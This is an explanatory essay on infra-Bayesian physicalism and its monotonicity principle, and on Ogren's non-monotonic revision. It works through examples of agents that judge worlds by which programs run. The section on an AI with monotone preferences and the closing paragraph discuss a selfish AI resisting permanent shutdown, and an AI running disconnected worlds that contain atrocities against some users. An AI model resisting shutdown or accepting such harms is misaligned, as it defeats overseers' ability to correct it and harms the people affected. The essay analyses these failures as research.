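Monotonicity leaves the agent a good deal of freedom. Kosoy illustrates this with a selfish agent that has no memory and can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Let R be the agent's program choosing an action after it sees red, and G the same program choosing after it sees green. The principle then amounts to four inequalities:

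L(neither) ≥ L(R)
L(neither) ≥ L(G)
L(R) ≥ L(R and G)
L(G) ≥ L(R and G)

Running neither program must be the worst outcome, or tied for worst, and running both must be the best, or tied for best. But the framework does not rank R alone against G alone. An agent that loves red and barely tolerates green could assign losses of 10 for neither, 1 for red, 8 for green and 0 for both, and would work hard to see a red room instead of a green one.

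The same applies to H and U. L_max is 6 for H alone and 9 for U alone, so an agent that can run only one of them will run H. But it is indifferent between U and nothing, and between H alone and H together with U, so in either case any small benefit would persuade it to run U. Someone who saw it choose only between H and U might think that it objects to misery, and would have to offer it one of these other choices to find out.

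Other monotone agents could want U to exist, but this one is indifferent to it. Its L_max comes from a loss under which U was bad, and indifference is the closest a monotone preference can come to dislike.

### Whether outputs can bring the wish back

Monotonicity compares only pairs with the same y, so the loss can vary with y in any way. An agent that dislikes misery can therefore assign a higher loss to U outputting a scream than to U outputting a contented sigh. But y gives U's output whether or not U is running. If nothing the agent does can alter that output, this part of the loss is the same whatever the agent chooses, and it does not fall when U is not running.

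The agent can change the outputs of programs that contain it. Suppose the agent is a judge, and program T simulates the judge's town, including the judge, and outputs whether the judge has anyone tortured. The judge's decision then determines T's output. If the agent's loss is 9 when T outputs that someone is tortured and 0 otherwise, the agent will not order torture. This loss is monotone because it does not depend on which programs are running.

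This brings back something close to the original wish, but the agent now cares about T's report whether or not any such town exists. Under L_max, it cannot limit its concern to real towns by assigning a loss of 9 only when T is running and reports torture. Whenever T's correct output is a report of torture, the worst case is that T is running, so the loss is 9 even if the agent knows of no such town.

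To prevent misery in the actual world by this method, the agent would need a program that simulates the actual world, including its starting conditions. Since it does not know which program that is, it would need a long list of candidates and a weight for each. The loss would then determine how much each possible world matters, but in this theory the agent's beliefs about physics are supposed to determine that. Kosoy thinks that the dependence on outputs makes no qualitative difference. That is right for a mind like U, whose life is fixed and whose existence is the only thing in question, but it is less clearly right for suffering that depends on the agent's own decisions.

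### Testing the assumptions

Using ordinary probabilities instead of sets of weightings would not solve the problem, according to Kosoy, because the bridge transform would then imply that, more or less, every program is always running. To see why, suppose there is a single program with two possible outputs, 0 and 1, and the agent gives each a probability of exactly 50%. Let n be the weight on the program not running, a the weight on its running with output 0, and b the weight on its running with output 1, so that a + b + n = 1.

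The second condition on weightings allows any change to the correct output. If the agent changes it to 0 everywhere, only b disappears, because α rules out output 0 only where the program runs with output 1. The remaining weight, a + n, is all on output 0 and must fit the agent's beliefs, so it can be at most 0.5. Likewise, if the agent changes the output to 1 everywhere, b + n can be at most 0.5. Adding the two gives a + b + 2n ≤ 1. Since a + b + n = 1, n must be zero.

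The same argument works for any other single probability. Weightings that add up to less than one can still give some weight to the program not running, so the result is not quite absolute. But ordinary probabilities would make the problem worse, because the agent would go from being unable to rule out that U is running to being nearly certain that it is.

Another option is to keep the sets of weightings and drop the worst-case rule. With the single lamp, the probability that the program runs ranges from 0.3 to 1. If the program's presence causes a loss of 9, the expected loss ranges from 2.7 to 9. An agent that looked only at the best case would use 2.7, and could reduce it to 0 by disconnecting the lamp. This optimist could want a program not to run, but it could not usefully want one to run, since in the best case every program it likes is already running. An agent that gave equal weight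 to the best and worst cases could usefully want either. For a program it disliked, disconnecting the lamp would lower the loss from 5.85 to 4.5. For a program it liked, whose absence caused a loss of 9, installing a reliable lamp would lower the loss from 3.15 to 0. The bias towards more programs therefore depends on pessimism as well as on downward closure.

Kosoy has a reason for the pessimism, though. If the truth lies anywhere within the agent's set of weightings, the agent will do at least as well on average as its worst case. Neither optimism nor a compromise guarantees this. When Filan asked what would be lost by averaging over the set, Kosoy replied that any average turns the agent back into an ordinary Bayesian, with guarantees only for worlds that match its prior beliefs. For example, an agent might have to predict a long sequence of zeros and ones in which the even positions follow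 a pattern and the odd ones follow no rule it has considered. If it treats the odd positions as fair coin tosses and they are not, it may also fail to learn the pattern in the even positions. An agent that is part of the universe can hardly avoid such gaps in what it has considered, because it cannot contain a complete description of something larger than itself. This is a good reason for caution about physics the agent does not understand, but a weaker reason for caution that, in the case of misery, leads the agent to do nothing.

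The derivation also depends on not counting copies, because α records only whether a program runs. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* centres its criticism on this. In its example, an agent can create a new person and torture him for a hundred years so that a child gets an ice cream. The agent assumes that the insides of quarks, which it has never observed, already contain vast numbers of exact copies of this victim but no copies of this child enjoying this ice cream. The agent takes the deal because, on that assumption, one more victim hardly matters.

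The essay's argument requires only that the badness of exact copies grow more slowly than their number. If it grows with the square root of the number and a trillion copies already exist, one more adds about half a millionth as much badness as the first did. If every copy counted in full, the new copy would matter as much as the first, provided that the number of possible hidden copies was limited. With no limit, the worst case would be infinitely bad with or without the new copy. Counting copies would therefore help, but the essay acknowledges that infra-Bayesian physicalism would need reworking to allow it.

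In a reply to the essay, Kosoy points out that planning for the worst leads to monotonicity only under another assumption, that the agent's uncertainty allows for anything to be simulated somewhere. The theory includes this assumption because it gives beliefs the tidy behaviour under refinement described above. Kosoy conjectures that this behaviour is important for learning, but says nobody yet knows whether it is necessary. Kosoy and Appel had earlier considered a simple way of removing downward closure, but set it aside because they expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn "in some way".

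This is the weakest part of the derivation. The example of the house with a computer in its basement shows that an agent should not be certain, from a rough description, that B is not running, but it does not show that the agent should act as if B certainly were running. People who see no sign of a hidden computer usually conclude that there probably isn't one, and change their minds if they find one. This ordinary way of reasoning violates Kosoy and Appel's requirement that new detail should only ever narrow beliefs.

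Downward closure also exempts hidden programs from the theory's usual penalty for complexity. Kosoy wants agents to favour simple hypotheses, so a theory of physics with an extra layer of machinery full of suffering people should start with a very low probability. But the bridge transform adds the possibility of those people to every hypothesis, including the simplest, without lowering its probability. It does so even when a more detailed description would reveal no new programs. Kosoy and Appel prove that this is the case if the extra details depend on programs only through the rough description, as when the exact paths of the light from a lamp depend only on whether the lamp is lit. An agent that knew its own world met this condition would still have to plan as though every miserable mind on its list were running.

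## What a monotone agent would want, and the defences offered

If running more programs can never raise an agent's loss, then nothing is worse for the agent than a universe that runs no programs. When a reader asked for an explanation of the monotonicity principle without symbols, Kosoy said that the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and that adding a separate world that has no contact with ours can never make things worse on balance. A monotone agent would therefore press a button that creates a sealed universe containing only people in agony, in exchange for any reward, however small.

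These conclusions assume that the outputs of programs are fixed, and they allow ties. For example, an agent that cares about only one person's program is indifferent between the end of everything and a universe that runs every program except that person's.

Kosoy and Appel conclude that, for a selfish agent, death must be the worst outcome and extra copies of the agent must always be beneficial. The principle supports only the weaker claim that extra copies never do harm. They make similar observations about unselfish agents, replacing death with the destruction of everything that matters, and copies of the agent with copies of the important part of the world.

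### The best-off copy

A selfish agent starts with a loss for each complete life, meaning a sequence of actions and observations up to some maximum length. The universe may run only the beginning of a life, or parts of several different lives. Kosoy and Appel therefore look at every history that the universe runs, which means that it runs the agent's program at each step. They give each history the loss of the worst complete life that begins that way, and then take the lowest result:

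L_selfish(y, α) = min over running histories h of [max over complete lives d that begin with h of L(d)].

Histories that branch apart belong to different copies of the agent. The agent's loss is therefore the loss of its best-off copy, and a life that ends early is scored as if it had continued in the worst possible way.

Suppose a life lasts at most three days, and each miserable day adds 10 to the loss while a pleasant day adds nothing.

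| What the universe runs | Loss for each copy | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| One copy: three pleasant days | 0 | 0 |
| One copy: a pleasant day, then death | 20 | 20 |
| One copy: a pleasant day, then two miserable ones | 20 | 20 |
| One copy: pleasant, miserable, pleasant | 10 | 10 |
| The copy above, plus one with three miserable days | 10 and 30 | 10 |

After one pleasant day, the agent gains nothing by dying to escape two days of misery, because both outcomes have a loss of 20. If there is any chance that one of those days will be pleasant, it prefers to live. In the last row, the copy with three miserable days makes no difference because another copy does better. Relieving that copy's misery would matter to the agent only if it made that copy the best off. Once one copy has three pleasant days, the agent wants nothing more.

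Kosoy and Appel call this definition somewhat arbitrary. Each running program could instead lower the loss by its own amount, so the effects of extra copies with different histories would add up. Kosoy preferred the minimum because it seemed less extreme than a sum. Under either definition, death is never better than a life of misery.

AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent learner, treats death differently. Its beliefs can have probabilities that add up to less than one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the shortfall as the chance of death, and proves that for such an agent dying is equivalent to entering a state with a reward of 0. Nothing is therefore worse than death if rewards range from 0 to 1. Shifting the same rewards down to range from −1 to 0 normally wouldn't change what an agent does, but here it means that nothing is better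 than death, and an agent that knows its environment will seek death. Kosoy and Appel's selfish agent ranks death last however the rewards are shifted, because it gives death the value of the worst continuation instead of a fixed number.

### Lives and menus

A monotone preference is reasonable in some settings. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options, or menu, now and pick one option from it later, like a diner who chooses a restaurant before choosing a meal. For someone with a preference for flexibility, adding options never makes a menu worse, and a menu with two dishes may be better than a menu with either one alone. Kreps showed that such a person chooses as if uncertain about their own future tastes.

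Gorno and Natenzon (2018) showed in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* that every monotone preference over menus can also be read as extreme pessimism about future tastes. Suppose a diner values a dish at 6 if they turn out to crave it and at 1 otherwise. A pessimistic diner values a menu of only fish at 1, assuming they will crave steak, and a menu of only steak at 1, assuming they will crave fish. A menu with both is worth 6, because the diner can order after finding out what they crave.

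The best-off-copy rule has the same structure, since it treats the copies' lives as a menu from which the agent takes the best. A bad dish does the diner no harm because the diner can order something else. But someone lives every life that the universe runs, and a person living a miserable one cannot exchange it for a happier copy's life. So the argument that makes it sensible to be monotone about options does not carry over to minds.

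### Whether humans are the exception

Another reader asked how the theory could describe humans, who easily imagine outcomes worse than death. Kosoy answered "I don't know", then listed possibilities ranging from boring to weird, some of which the original article also lists.

The article's most plausible option is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists. Our ancestors did not need to be perfect physicalists, and people took many centuries to stop thinking of human minds as metaphysically special. Kosoy and Appel suggest that we may need a separate theory of agents who see themselves as separate from the physical universe. Besides their physics, such agents might need a theory of which of several copies of themselves they will experience being.

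This could explain why humans have preferences that the original theory rules out, but it does not show that those preferences rest on a mistake about physics. Believing that minds are computations, and that their own mind has no special place in the universe, does not give someone a reason to stop thinking it bad that a computation in a distant galaxy is in agony.

Another reader offered an evolutionary explanation, which they admitted was speculative. Our ancestors had to avoid situations that threatened their chances of reproducing, so evolution gave us an aversion to intense suffering so strong that it can become a wish not to exist. This may help explain why people in terrible pain want to die, but it does little to explain why we would want a stranger's miserable life never to begin. Evolution presumably also explains why we value happy lives, and hardly anyone takes that as a reason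 to stop valuing them.

In a stranger version on Kosoy's list, humans would, after enough thought, correctly conclude that a deity or the operator of a simulation created their world. The creator would be a physicalist even though humans were not. Kosoy gives no argument that reflection would lead humans to this conclusion.

The next defence is that the theory may be wrong or incomplete. Kosoy thought that the obvious extensions looked uglier and might break something important. About a year after the article, Kosoy still considered the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every known solution required accepting something philosophically strange. This defence has held up best, since *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* sets out a version of the theory without the principle.

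### Death that may not be final

Kosoy and Appel also suggest that people who seem to prefer death to torture may not fully believe in death. Death is irreversible, so every death is the agent's first, and no agent can learn from experience what follows. An open-minded agent will assign some probability to surviving in some form, and so will rank apparent death above the worst possible outcome.

Suppose real death has a loss of 10, a life of torture 9 and a pleasant afterlife 0. If the agent assigns probability q to a pleasant afterlife, apparent death has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − q), which is less than 9 when q is greater than 0.1. An agent that gave a one-in-five chance to a pleasant afterlife would therefore choose apparent death over a life of torture, even though it considers real death worse than torture.

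The agent makes the familiar choice of death over torture, but for an odd reason. Someone who wants to die to escape torture usually wants the experience to stop, so proof that death is final would reassure them. The same proof would make this agent choose torture. The agent also has no reason to fear hell, because even an eternity of torment is no worse for it than real death. Hamlet reasons in the opposite way, putting up with life because he dreads what may come after it.

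Kosoy and Appel think that similar reasoning applies to unselfish agents, who might doubt that the destruction of everything was final. But people also object to creating a miserable person in a world that is otherwise doing well. If they decide not to create that person, nobody dies and nothing is destroyed, so there is no apparent ending for them to doubt.

### A universe with limited room

A more practical defence starts from cosmology. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, and in the far future space will approach a state called de Sitter space, in which every observer has a horizon beyond which no signal can reach them. *Notes on de Sitter space* (2026) puts the distance to our horizon at around ten billion light years. *Universal Limits on Computation* argues that this sets a finite limit on how much information any observer can ever process. If consciousness is a form of computation,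 that limit also restricts how long any civilisation can last. Kosoy infers that only a limited number of programs can run. An agent that merely likes some programs will, in effect, oppose others because they use computing capacity that its preferred programs could use.

Suppose there are two happy minds, H₁ and H₂, and one miserable mind, U. Each takes up one place. The agent's loss is 5 if none of them runs. Running H₁ lowers it by 3, running H₂ lowers it by 2, and running U doesn't change it.

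| Programs running | Loss | Fits in two places? | Fits in three places? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ and H₂ | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| H₁ and U | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| H₂ and U | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| H₁, H₂ and U | 0 | No | Yes |

With two places, running U adds at least 2 to the loss because it displaces a happy mind, so the agent will keep U out as if it objected to misery. With three places, the agent can run both happy minds and have a loss of 0 with or without U, so the apparent aversion disappears.

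Even when room is limited, the agent objects to U for the wrong reason. It would mind a program that calculated digits of pi just as much, because that program would also displace H₂. A short program of extreme agony might need very little room, so the agent would hardly mind it. If U had to run anyway, the agent would also have no reason to make it less miserable.

Spare room is also more likely than it might seem, because copies don't count in this theory. An agent with a finite list of happy programs can run each one once, and then needs extra room only to make it more certain that they run. An agent that could always think of another happy program would never have spare room, so it wouldn't run U without getting something in return. But even this agent would not object to the sealed universe of people in agony, because that universe takes up no room in ours.

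The defence also makes the badness of misery depend on a fact about physics. *A Computational Anthropic Principle* (2010) points out that if the cosmological constant, which accelerates the universe's expansion, were zero, an observer in the far future could have infinite entropy available, and so no comparable limit on computing. Even if infinite universes have little influence on the agent's choices, as Kosoy argues, it is hard to believe that torture is bad only because it uses resources that could have gone to someone happy.

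### Hell without experience, and accepting the result

The last and weirdest item on Kosoy's list is that we may be confused to think hell is worse than death. Perhaps people in hell have no qualia (what experiences feel like from the inside). Kosoy connects this to the idea that only your best-off future copy matters to you. If there is always a "dead copy" of you, your experience passes to it whenever something worse than death happens to the apparent you.

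In effect, this makes every fate worse than death exactly as bad as death. That is difficult to reconcile with computationalism, because the program of a person in agony still runs, processes the pain and produces the cries. We would need a reason to think that feeling disappears once life becomes worse than death. People who have survived periods when they would have preferred to die often remember what those periods felt like. The idea would also be dangerous to act on, because it would imply that the worst suffering is the least urgent to relieve.

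The remaining option is to accept the result and conclude that we should never count a mind's existence as bad. Augustine reached a similar conclusion on theological grounds. Infra-Bayesian physicalism offers a much weaker reason for it. Its agents ignore the badness of misery only because they can never rule out that the misery is already happening. If you could never rule out a fire in your house, you might have trouble planning around fires, but you would have no reason to conclude that they were harmless.

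### An AI with monotone preferences

Kosoy and Appel developed the theory partly to help align AI systems with what people want. One clear advantage is that losses depend on programs, so an AI could in principle adopt a user's loss function even if it perceived and acted on the world quite differently from the user. But a monotone AI will not want quite what its users want if they are not monotone.

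A selfish AI would have a reason to resist being shut down, as Kosoy and Appel point out. Permanent shutdown is death for such an agent, so it would prefer any other future, however bad. A temporary shutdown need not be a problem. Kosoy told Filan that what matters is whether the agent's sequence of actions and observations later continues from the same point, as a person's does after sleep. An AI that expected its operators to restart it would lose nothing by stopping, and neither would one that knew a better-off copy was running elsewhere. The AI would have the most reason to resist if its operators wanted to shut down the only copy permanently.

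To model an unselfish AI, Kosoy and Appel consider one whose user cares about a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to fixed rules. The AI learns the user's loss for each complete history of the grid. It then applies a version of the best-off-copy rule, judging the universe by the best history the universe runs and assuming the worst about any history that breaks off. Kosoy and Appel argue that the outcome would be close to optimal for the user in all probable scenarios.

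Their optimism is easier to understand if the AI cares about the history of a whole world. An empty grid and a grid full of suffering are then two histories of the same automaton. The universe runs the automaton either way, so the AI can prefer the empty grid. If the AI's loss depended only on the programs of individual people, an empty world would run nothing the AI valued and would rank last. Kosoy and Appel suggest that human values could be based on a "theory of people" implicit in our brains, which may be closer to this second kind of loss.

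Kosoy and Appel describe two situations in which the AI might choose wrongly. In the first, it must choose between the destruction of everything and a future that is even worse, and it would choose the future. They reply that if these are the only options left, something has probably gone terribly wrong already.

This reply doesn't account for gambles. Suppose the user assigns a loss of 0 to a good future, 10 to the destruction of everything and 100 to the worst possible future. The AI treats destruction as a history that breaks off, so it also assigns destruction a loss of 100. The first of two plans has a 10% chance of the worst future, the second has a 20% chance of destruction, and both otherwise lead to a good future. The expected losses are 10 and 2 for the user, but 10 and 20 for the AI. The AI therefore chooses the first plan and the user would choose the second, although nothing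 has yet gone wrong and both plans will probably turn out well.

In the second situation, the AI creates several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad. It judges the result by the best of them, so the bad ones don't count. Kosoy and Appel think an AI would usually have no incentive to do this, but they mention that an AI serving several users might give each one a separate world. The world that suited Alice might then contain atrocities against Bob.

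The bad world could also be the one we already live in. If an AI ran a good world in a large enough simulation, it would have no further reason to improve ours. A simulation that large may never be feasible. Kosoy and Appel expect milder problems from AI systems that imitate people instead of learning their loss functions, but they warn that they could easily have overlooked other failures.

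## A revised framework that allows a program to be unwanted

Marcus Ogren published the revision, *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism*, in April 2025 and credits all of its mathematics to Kosoy. The revision keeps the sets of weightings, the pairs (y, α) and the rule of planning for the worst case, and changes only the step from beliefs about physics to beliefs about which programs run.

### What an agent may believe about programs

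Ogren first defines an acceptable set of beliefs about programs without mentioning physics. A computationalist hypothesis is a set Θ of weightings on pairs (y, α), where y is the correct assignment of outputs and α is the set of assignments that the physical world leaves possible. Θ must meet two conditions.

The first, as in the original bridge transform, is that y belongs to α wherever a weighting has weight.

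The second condition concerns what happens when y changes and α stays the same. Let s be any rule that replaces each assignment with an assignment, possibly the same one. Apply s to the correct assignment throughout a weighting θ, and delete the weight wherever the new assignment lies outside α. The result is

θₛ(y′, α) = the sum of θ(y, α) over every y with s(y) = y′, if y′ is in α, and 0 otherwise.

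If θ is in Θ, then θₛ must also be in Θ for every rule s. For example, if Γ is {1, 2, 3}, a hypothesis that allows full weight on (1, {1, 2, 3}) must also allow full weight on (2, {1, 2, 3}) and (3, {1, 2, 3}). A hypothesis that allows full weight on (1, {1}) need not allow any other assignment.

An agent can be sure of a result only if something in the universe has computed it. Suppose an agent is sure that 7 × 9 = 63. If α also contained assignments on which the answer is 42, the second condition would force the agent to take 42 seriously. So every member of α must agree on 63, which means that something in the universe has computed 7 × 9. The agent's own mental arithmetic would be enough.

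The second condition also links programs to one another. A machine might start an unhappy mind U if a certain lottery program outputs 7, and otherwise do nothing. Whether U runs then reveals whether the lottery program's output is 7, so the physical world must contain that fact. Ogren proves this in general. A lottery program with only two possible outputs must be running, but one with more may be running only in part, since the world only has to determine whether the output is 7.

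Neither condition requires an agent to allow for the possibility that extra programs are running. A hypothesis on which U is certainly not running is acceptable, and so is every hypothesis of the original theory.

### Keeping the beliefs with the fewest running programs

An agent still needs a way to get from physics to a computationalist hypothesis. The original bridge transform, which Ogren calls liberal, accepts every weighting consistent with the agent's physics, including those on which every program runs. The new one, the conservative bridge transform, starts from the same weightings and discards most of them.

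To decide which ones to keep, it uses the information order. One weighting is higher than another in this order if you can get it from the other by moving weight to larger sets α, by adding weight, or by doing both. The correct outputs and the physical state stay as they were. Since a larger α means that fewer programs are running, going up the order means assuming fewer running programs. The construction then has four steps:

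1. Apply the original bridge transform to the agent's beliefs about programs and physics.
2. Keep only the maximal weightings, meaning those with nothing higher in the information order.
3. Add every weighting obtained from these by changing the correct outputs and deleting weight that no longer fits, as in the second condition above.
4. Add all mixtures and limits of the results, and then every weighting that gives no possibility a higher weight than one of these does.

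The second step removes the monotonicity principle. The third restores the second condition, which the maximal weightings might not meet. The fourth makes the result a proper infra-Bayesian set of beliefs. This step allows the agent to lower a weight but not to move it towards more running programs, so it does not undo the second step. Kosoy informally interprets this to mean that a program doesn't run unless the agent's physics contains a reason why it must.

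Ogren proves that the conservative transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis. If an agent starts with such a hypothesis, treats the facts about programs as though they were the physical state, and applies the transform again, it gets back the same hypothesis (Proposition 3). Every computationalist hypothesis is therefore the conservative transform of some beliefs about programs and physics (Corollary 1), so the new theory can express any acceptable belief about which programs are running, including the belief that a particular program is not running.

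The revision makes a difference only for agents that dislike some program. It changes nothing for an agent whose loss is monotone and never negative, because that agent's expected loss never falls when weight moves up the information order. Its worst case is therefore always among the maximal weightings, which both transforms contain.

### The unreliable lamp under the new transform

In the earlier example of the unreliable lamp, the lamp is lit with probability 0.7 if the program's output is 0 and 0.4 if the output is 1, and the agent has no information about which output is correct. If the agent's loss is 9 when the program is present and 0 when it is absent, the original transform gives an expected loss of 9.

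"Not running" can still receive at most 0.7 of the weight. The other 0.3 must go to "running", and the conservative transform discards any weighting that moves more weight there. The expected loss is therefore 0.3 × 9 = 2.7.

This is correct for weightings that add up to one. But the theory also allows weightings that add up to less, and one of these is maximal even though it puts slightly more weight on "running":

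| Correct output | Program | Lamp lit | Lamp dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Running | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 | Not running | 0.2 | 0.3 |

These weights add up to 0.85. They fit the agent's physics if each output has a probability of one half, since 0.35 is half of 0.7, 0.2 is half of 0.4, and 0.3 is half of 0.6. They still fit after any change to the correct output. For example, if the output becomes 0 everywhere, the totals are 0.55 for the lit lamp and 0.3 for the dark one, within the limits of 0.7 and 0.3.

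Nothing is higher in the information order. Adding weight anywhere would break one of these limits. Moving weight from "running" to "not running" also fails. If the agent swaps the two outputs, the 0.3 for the dark lamp belongs to output 0, and that is possible only if output 0 has a probability of one. Any weight moved to "not running" would end up on output 1, which has no probability left.

The weighting therefore survives and raises the worst case to 0.35 × 9 = 3.15. No surviving weighting puts more than 0.35 on "running". The worst case exceeds 2.7 because this lamp errs more often for one output than for the other. It would not exceed 2.7 if the lamp erred equally often for both.

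| How the lamp depends on the program | Original expected loss | Revised expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| It always shows the output | 9 | 9 |
| It is lit with probability 0.7 or 0.4 | 9 | 3.15 |
| It is lit with probability 0.6 or 0.4 | 9 | 1.8 |
| It does not depend on the program | 9 | 0 |

An agent that dislikes the program now has a reason to weaken the connection between the program and the lamp, and a stronger reason to cut it. An agent that likes the program and loses 9 if the program is absent still has an expected loss of 6.3 with the original lamp.

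### The happy and unhappy programs again

The same change restores the two-way preference over the happy mind H and the unhappy mind U. The agent with this preference had a loss of 5 if neither mind ran, 2 if only H ran, 9 if only U ran and 6 if both ran. Suppose the agent's physics either reliably reveals a program's output or does not depend on the program at all.

| Programs whose outputs physics reveals | Original expected loss | Revised expected loss |
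|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9 | 5 |
| H alone | 6 | 2 |
| U alone | 9 | 9 |
| H and U | 6 | 6 |

The revised column repeats the agent's own figures. If physics depends on neither program, every maximal weighting leaves both outputs open, so neither program runs in the worst case. If physics reveals only H's output, every maximal weighting leaves U's output open.

The agent now values preventing U at 4 in its choices as well as in its figures. Given a choice between a button that leaves neither mind running and one that creates both, it presses the first (5 against 6), whereas the original agent pressed the second. It would also refuse to create a sealed universe of people in agony unless it got enough in return.

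### When learning more adds possibilities

The revision loses the refinement property, so narrowing a belief can now add possibilities. In Ogren's example of one program and one physical state, Γ is {1, 2}.

While the agent has no idea whether 1 or 2 is correct, the conservative transform puts all the weight on the pairs (1, {1, 2}) and (2, {1, 2}). Once the agent is certain of 1, all the weight is on (1, {1}), which the transform previously excluded. If the program's presence gives the agent a loss of 9, learning that 1 is correct has raised the agent's expected loss from 0 to 9.

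In this case the result is less strange than it looks, because the agent's knowledge is a physical trace of the output. If the program is a mind in pain, an agent that finds out exactly how the program behaves causes that pain and should count it as a loss.

The transform is harder to excuse when the agent learns about the world instead of about the program. For the house with program B's computer in the basement, a rough description that mentions only the lights now implies that B is certainly not running, while a detailed description implies that it is. The agent was therefore certain of something false while it relied on the rough description.

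The agent can still have doubts if it divides its belief between several hypotheses. Suppose it gives 95% probability to a house without a basement computer and 5% to a house where such a computer will start running U tomorrow, and U's presence would be a loss of 9. The expected loss from U is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, so the agent will accept a loss of 0.3 to search the basement and switch the computer off. At a probability of 2%, the expected loss is 0.18 and the search is not worthwhile. The original agent would not search at any probability. A sensible person treats the risk as the revised agent does, and a hypothesis that adds a layer of hidden suffering gets the usual reduction in probability for its complexity.

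An agent's pessimism protects it only if one of its hypotheses includes the hidden computer. The extreme case is an agent with no idea which outputs are correct, what the physical world is like or how the two are connected. Every combination is possible under the original transform, but under the conservative transform, as Ogren acknowledges, programs and physics are definitely not connected, so no program is running. If the agent only wants to avoid misery, its expected loss under total ignorance is therefore 0.

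This is the most serious weakness of the revision. Planning for the worst was supposed to protect an agent from gaps in its knowledge. The revised agent still plans for the worst when it wants a program to run, but when it wants a program not to run, it assumes the best about whatever it doesn't know. The original theory had the opposite problem, since its agent treated every unwanted program as already running. An agent protected against ignorance about both wanted and unwanted programs would need a transform somewhere between the original and the revised one.

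Ogren suggests looking for a list of properties that only one bridge transform could satisfy. Such a list might settle whether the conservative transform is the right one, or lead to a better one. It could not include the full refinement property, at least if agents are to be certain that some programs are not running.

### Whether such an agent can learn

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel considered a simple repair, keeping only the maximal points of the bridge transform, but set it aside because they feared it would damage learning. The 2025 version is close to that repair, with an extra step that restores the second condition.

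Ogren writes that the revision makes much of the 2021 article obsolete, especially its discussion of monotonicity. But Kosoy still thinks the monotonicity principle contains some truth about learning, even in the new framework, namely that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that a program isn't running.

These views are compatible. An agent can want U not to run, and can start out confident that it isn't running, without having learned this from evidence. Suppose two worlds look the same to the agent, and U runs in a distant galaxy in only one of them. The agent can't find out by observation which world it is in. If it assigns a low probability to U running, that is because the world without U is simpler. Ogren is therefore right that the strange preferences are no longer compulsory, but Kosoy's original reason for them still applies.

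The difficulty limits the guarantees anyone could prove. Learning theorists usually measure an agent by its regret, which is how much worse it does than if it had known the truth from the start. They try to prove that regret becomes small as the agent gains experience. No such result can hold for the two worlds above if the agent's best action depends on whether U is running. A guarantee would have to exclude such cases or measure the agent against its own starting beliefs.

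As of April 2025, nobody had proved a result of this kind for the revised theory. Ogren calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole in infra-Bayesian physicalism now that monotonicity is resolved, and thinks regret bounds are essential for showing that an agent is safe. Before proving such bounds, researchers would have to define regret for agents that care about programs. The fear that the repair would damage learning has therefore been neither confirmed nor ruled out.

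The more recent *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) studies a different kind of agent, whose loss depends only on its whole sequence of actions and observations. After an observation, this agent keeps a record of what was at stake in the outcomes that did not occur, which an ordinary Bayesian would discard. This record keeps its later choices consistent with its earlier plans. But the agent cannot care whether an unobserved mind is running, so its success at learning is weak evidence of how Ogren's agents would perform.

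### Simulated suffering

The revision matters most directly for what AI researchers call mindcrime, which is harm to minds that exist only inside a computer's simulations. To predict how a person would react to torture, an AI could simulate the person being tortured in so much detail that, under computationalism, it would have tortured someone.

Ogren argues that infra-Bayesian physicalism handles this problem by default, because its agents don't care where a program runs, whether in a human brain, in a supercomputer under Siberia or in their own thoughts. An agent that dislikes a program can still use rules of thumb to narrow down what the program would do, but it will avoid simulating the program in enough detail to learn exactly what it would do.

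This works only with the revised transform. Suppose a detailed simulation would improve the agent's plans enough to lower its loss by 2, but would also run U, which would raise its loss by 4. The revised agent refuses to run the simulation. The original agent would run it for any improvement, however small, because it already assumes that U is running. The revised theory allows an agent to object to mindcrime, but only if someone gives it a loss function that counts running U as bad.

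It is also unclear how much detail in a simulation is too much. A simulation may settle some facts about a mind's behaviour and leave others open, so that α excludes some but not all of the mind's possible outputs. The theory can describe this situation exactly, but how bad it is depends on the agent's loss function. An agent whose loss counted only complete runs could simulate almost all of a mind's agony without incurring any loss for it.

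An agent that avoids mindcrime too carefully may be unable to learn. Kosoy has proposed a definition of learning for these agents in which a training module tries out plans by running thought experiments on a simulator. The definition ignores the side effects of those experiments, including any suffering in them, because an agent that had to account for them could not experiment as freely as learning requires. Ogren accepts that some willingness to risk mindcrime may be necessary, and suggests that the agent could disregard it on a single trusted computer. This would confine any such suffering to that computer but would not limit how many different minds could suffer there.

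### Selfish agents with several copies

The original theory led Kosoy and Appel to judge a selfish agent by its best-off copy. Ogren points out that the revision also allows many other rules. Suppose an agent has two copies, one with a loss of 10 and the other with a loss of 30, and it can reduce the second loss to 20. Under the original rule, this is no improvement, because the best-off copy still has a loss of 10.

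| Rule for combining the copies | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Best-off copy | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 40 | 30 |
| Worst-off copy | 30 | 20 |

Only the best-off rule gives the agent no reason to help. The other three rules can also make an extra copy unwelcome. A third copy with a loss of 50 would raise the total loss and the worst-off copy's loss. It would also raise the average loss, to 30 if the agent had not yet helped the second copy.

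Death also no longer has to be the worst outcome. Suppose a life can last three days, and the agent assigns a loss of 0 to a pleasant day, 10 to a day it does not live to see and 20 to a miserable day. Dying after one pleasant day has a loss of 20, while living through two more miserable days has a loss of 40, so the agent would rather die, even with proof that death was final. It would choose to live if it expected the two remaining days to be pleasant, since its loss would then be 0. An AI with such a loss would have no general reason to resist permanent shutdown, though it would resist if it expected its future to go well.

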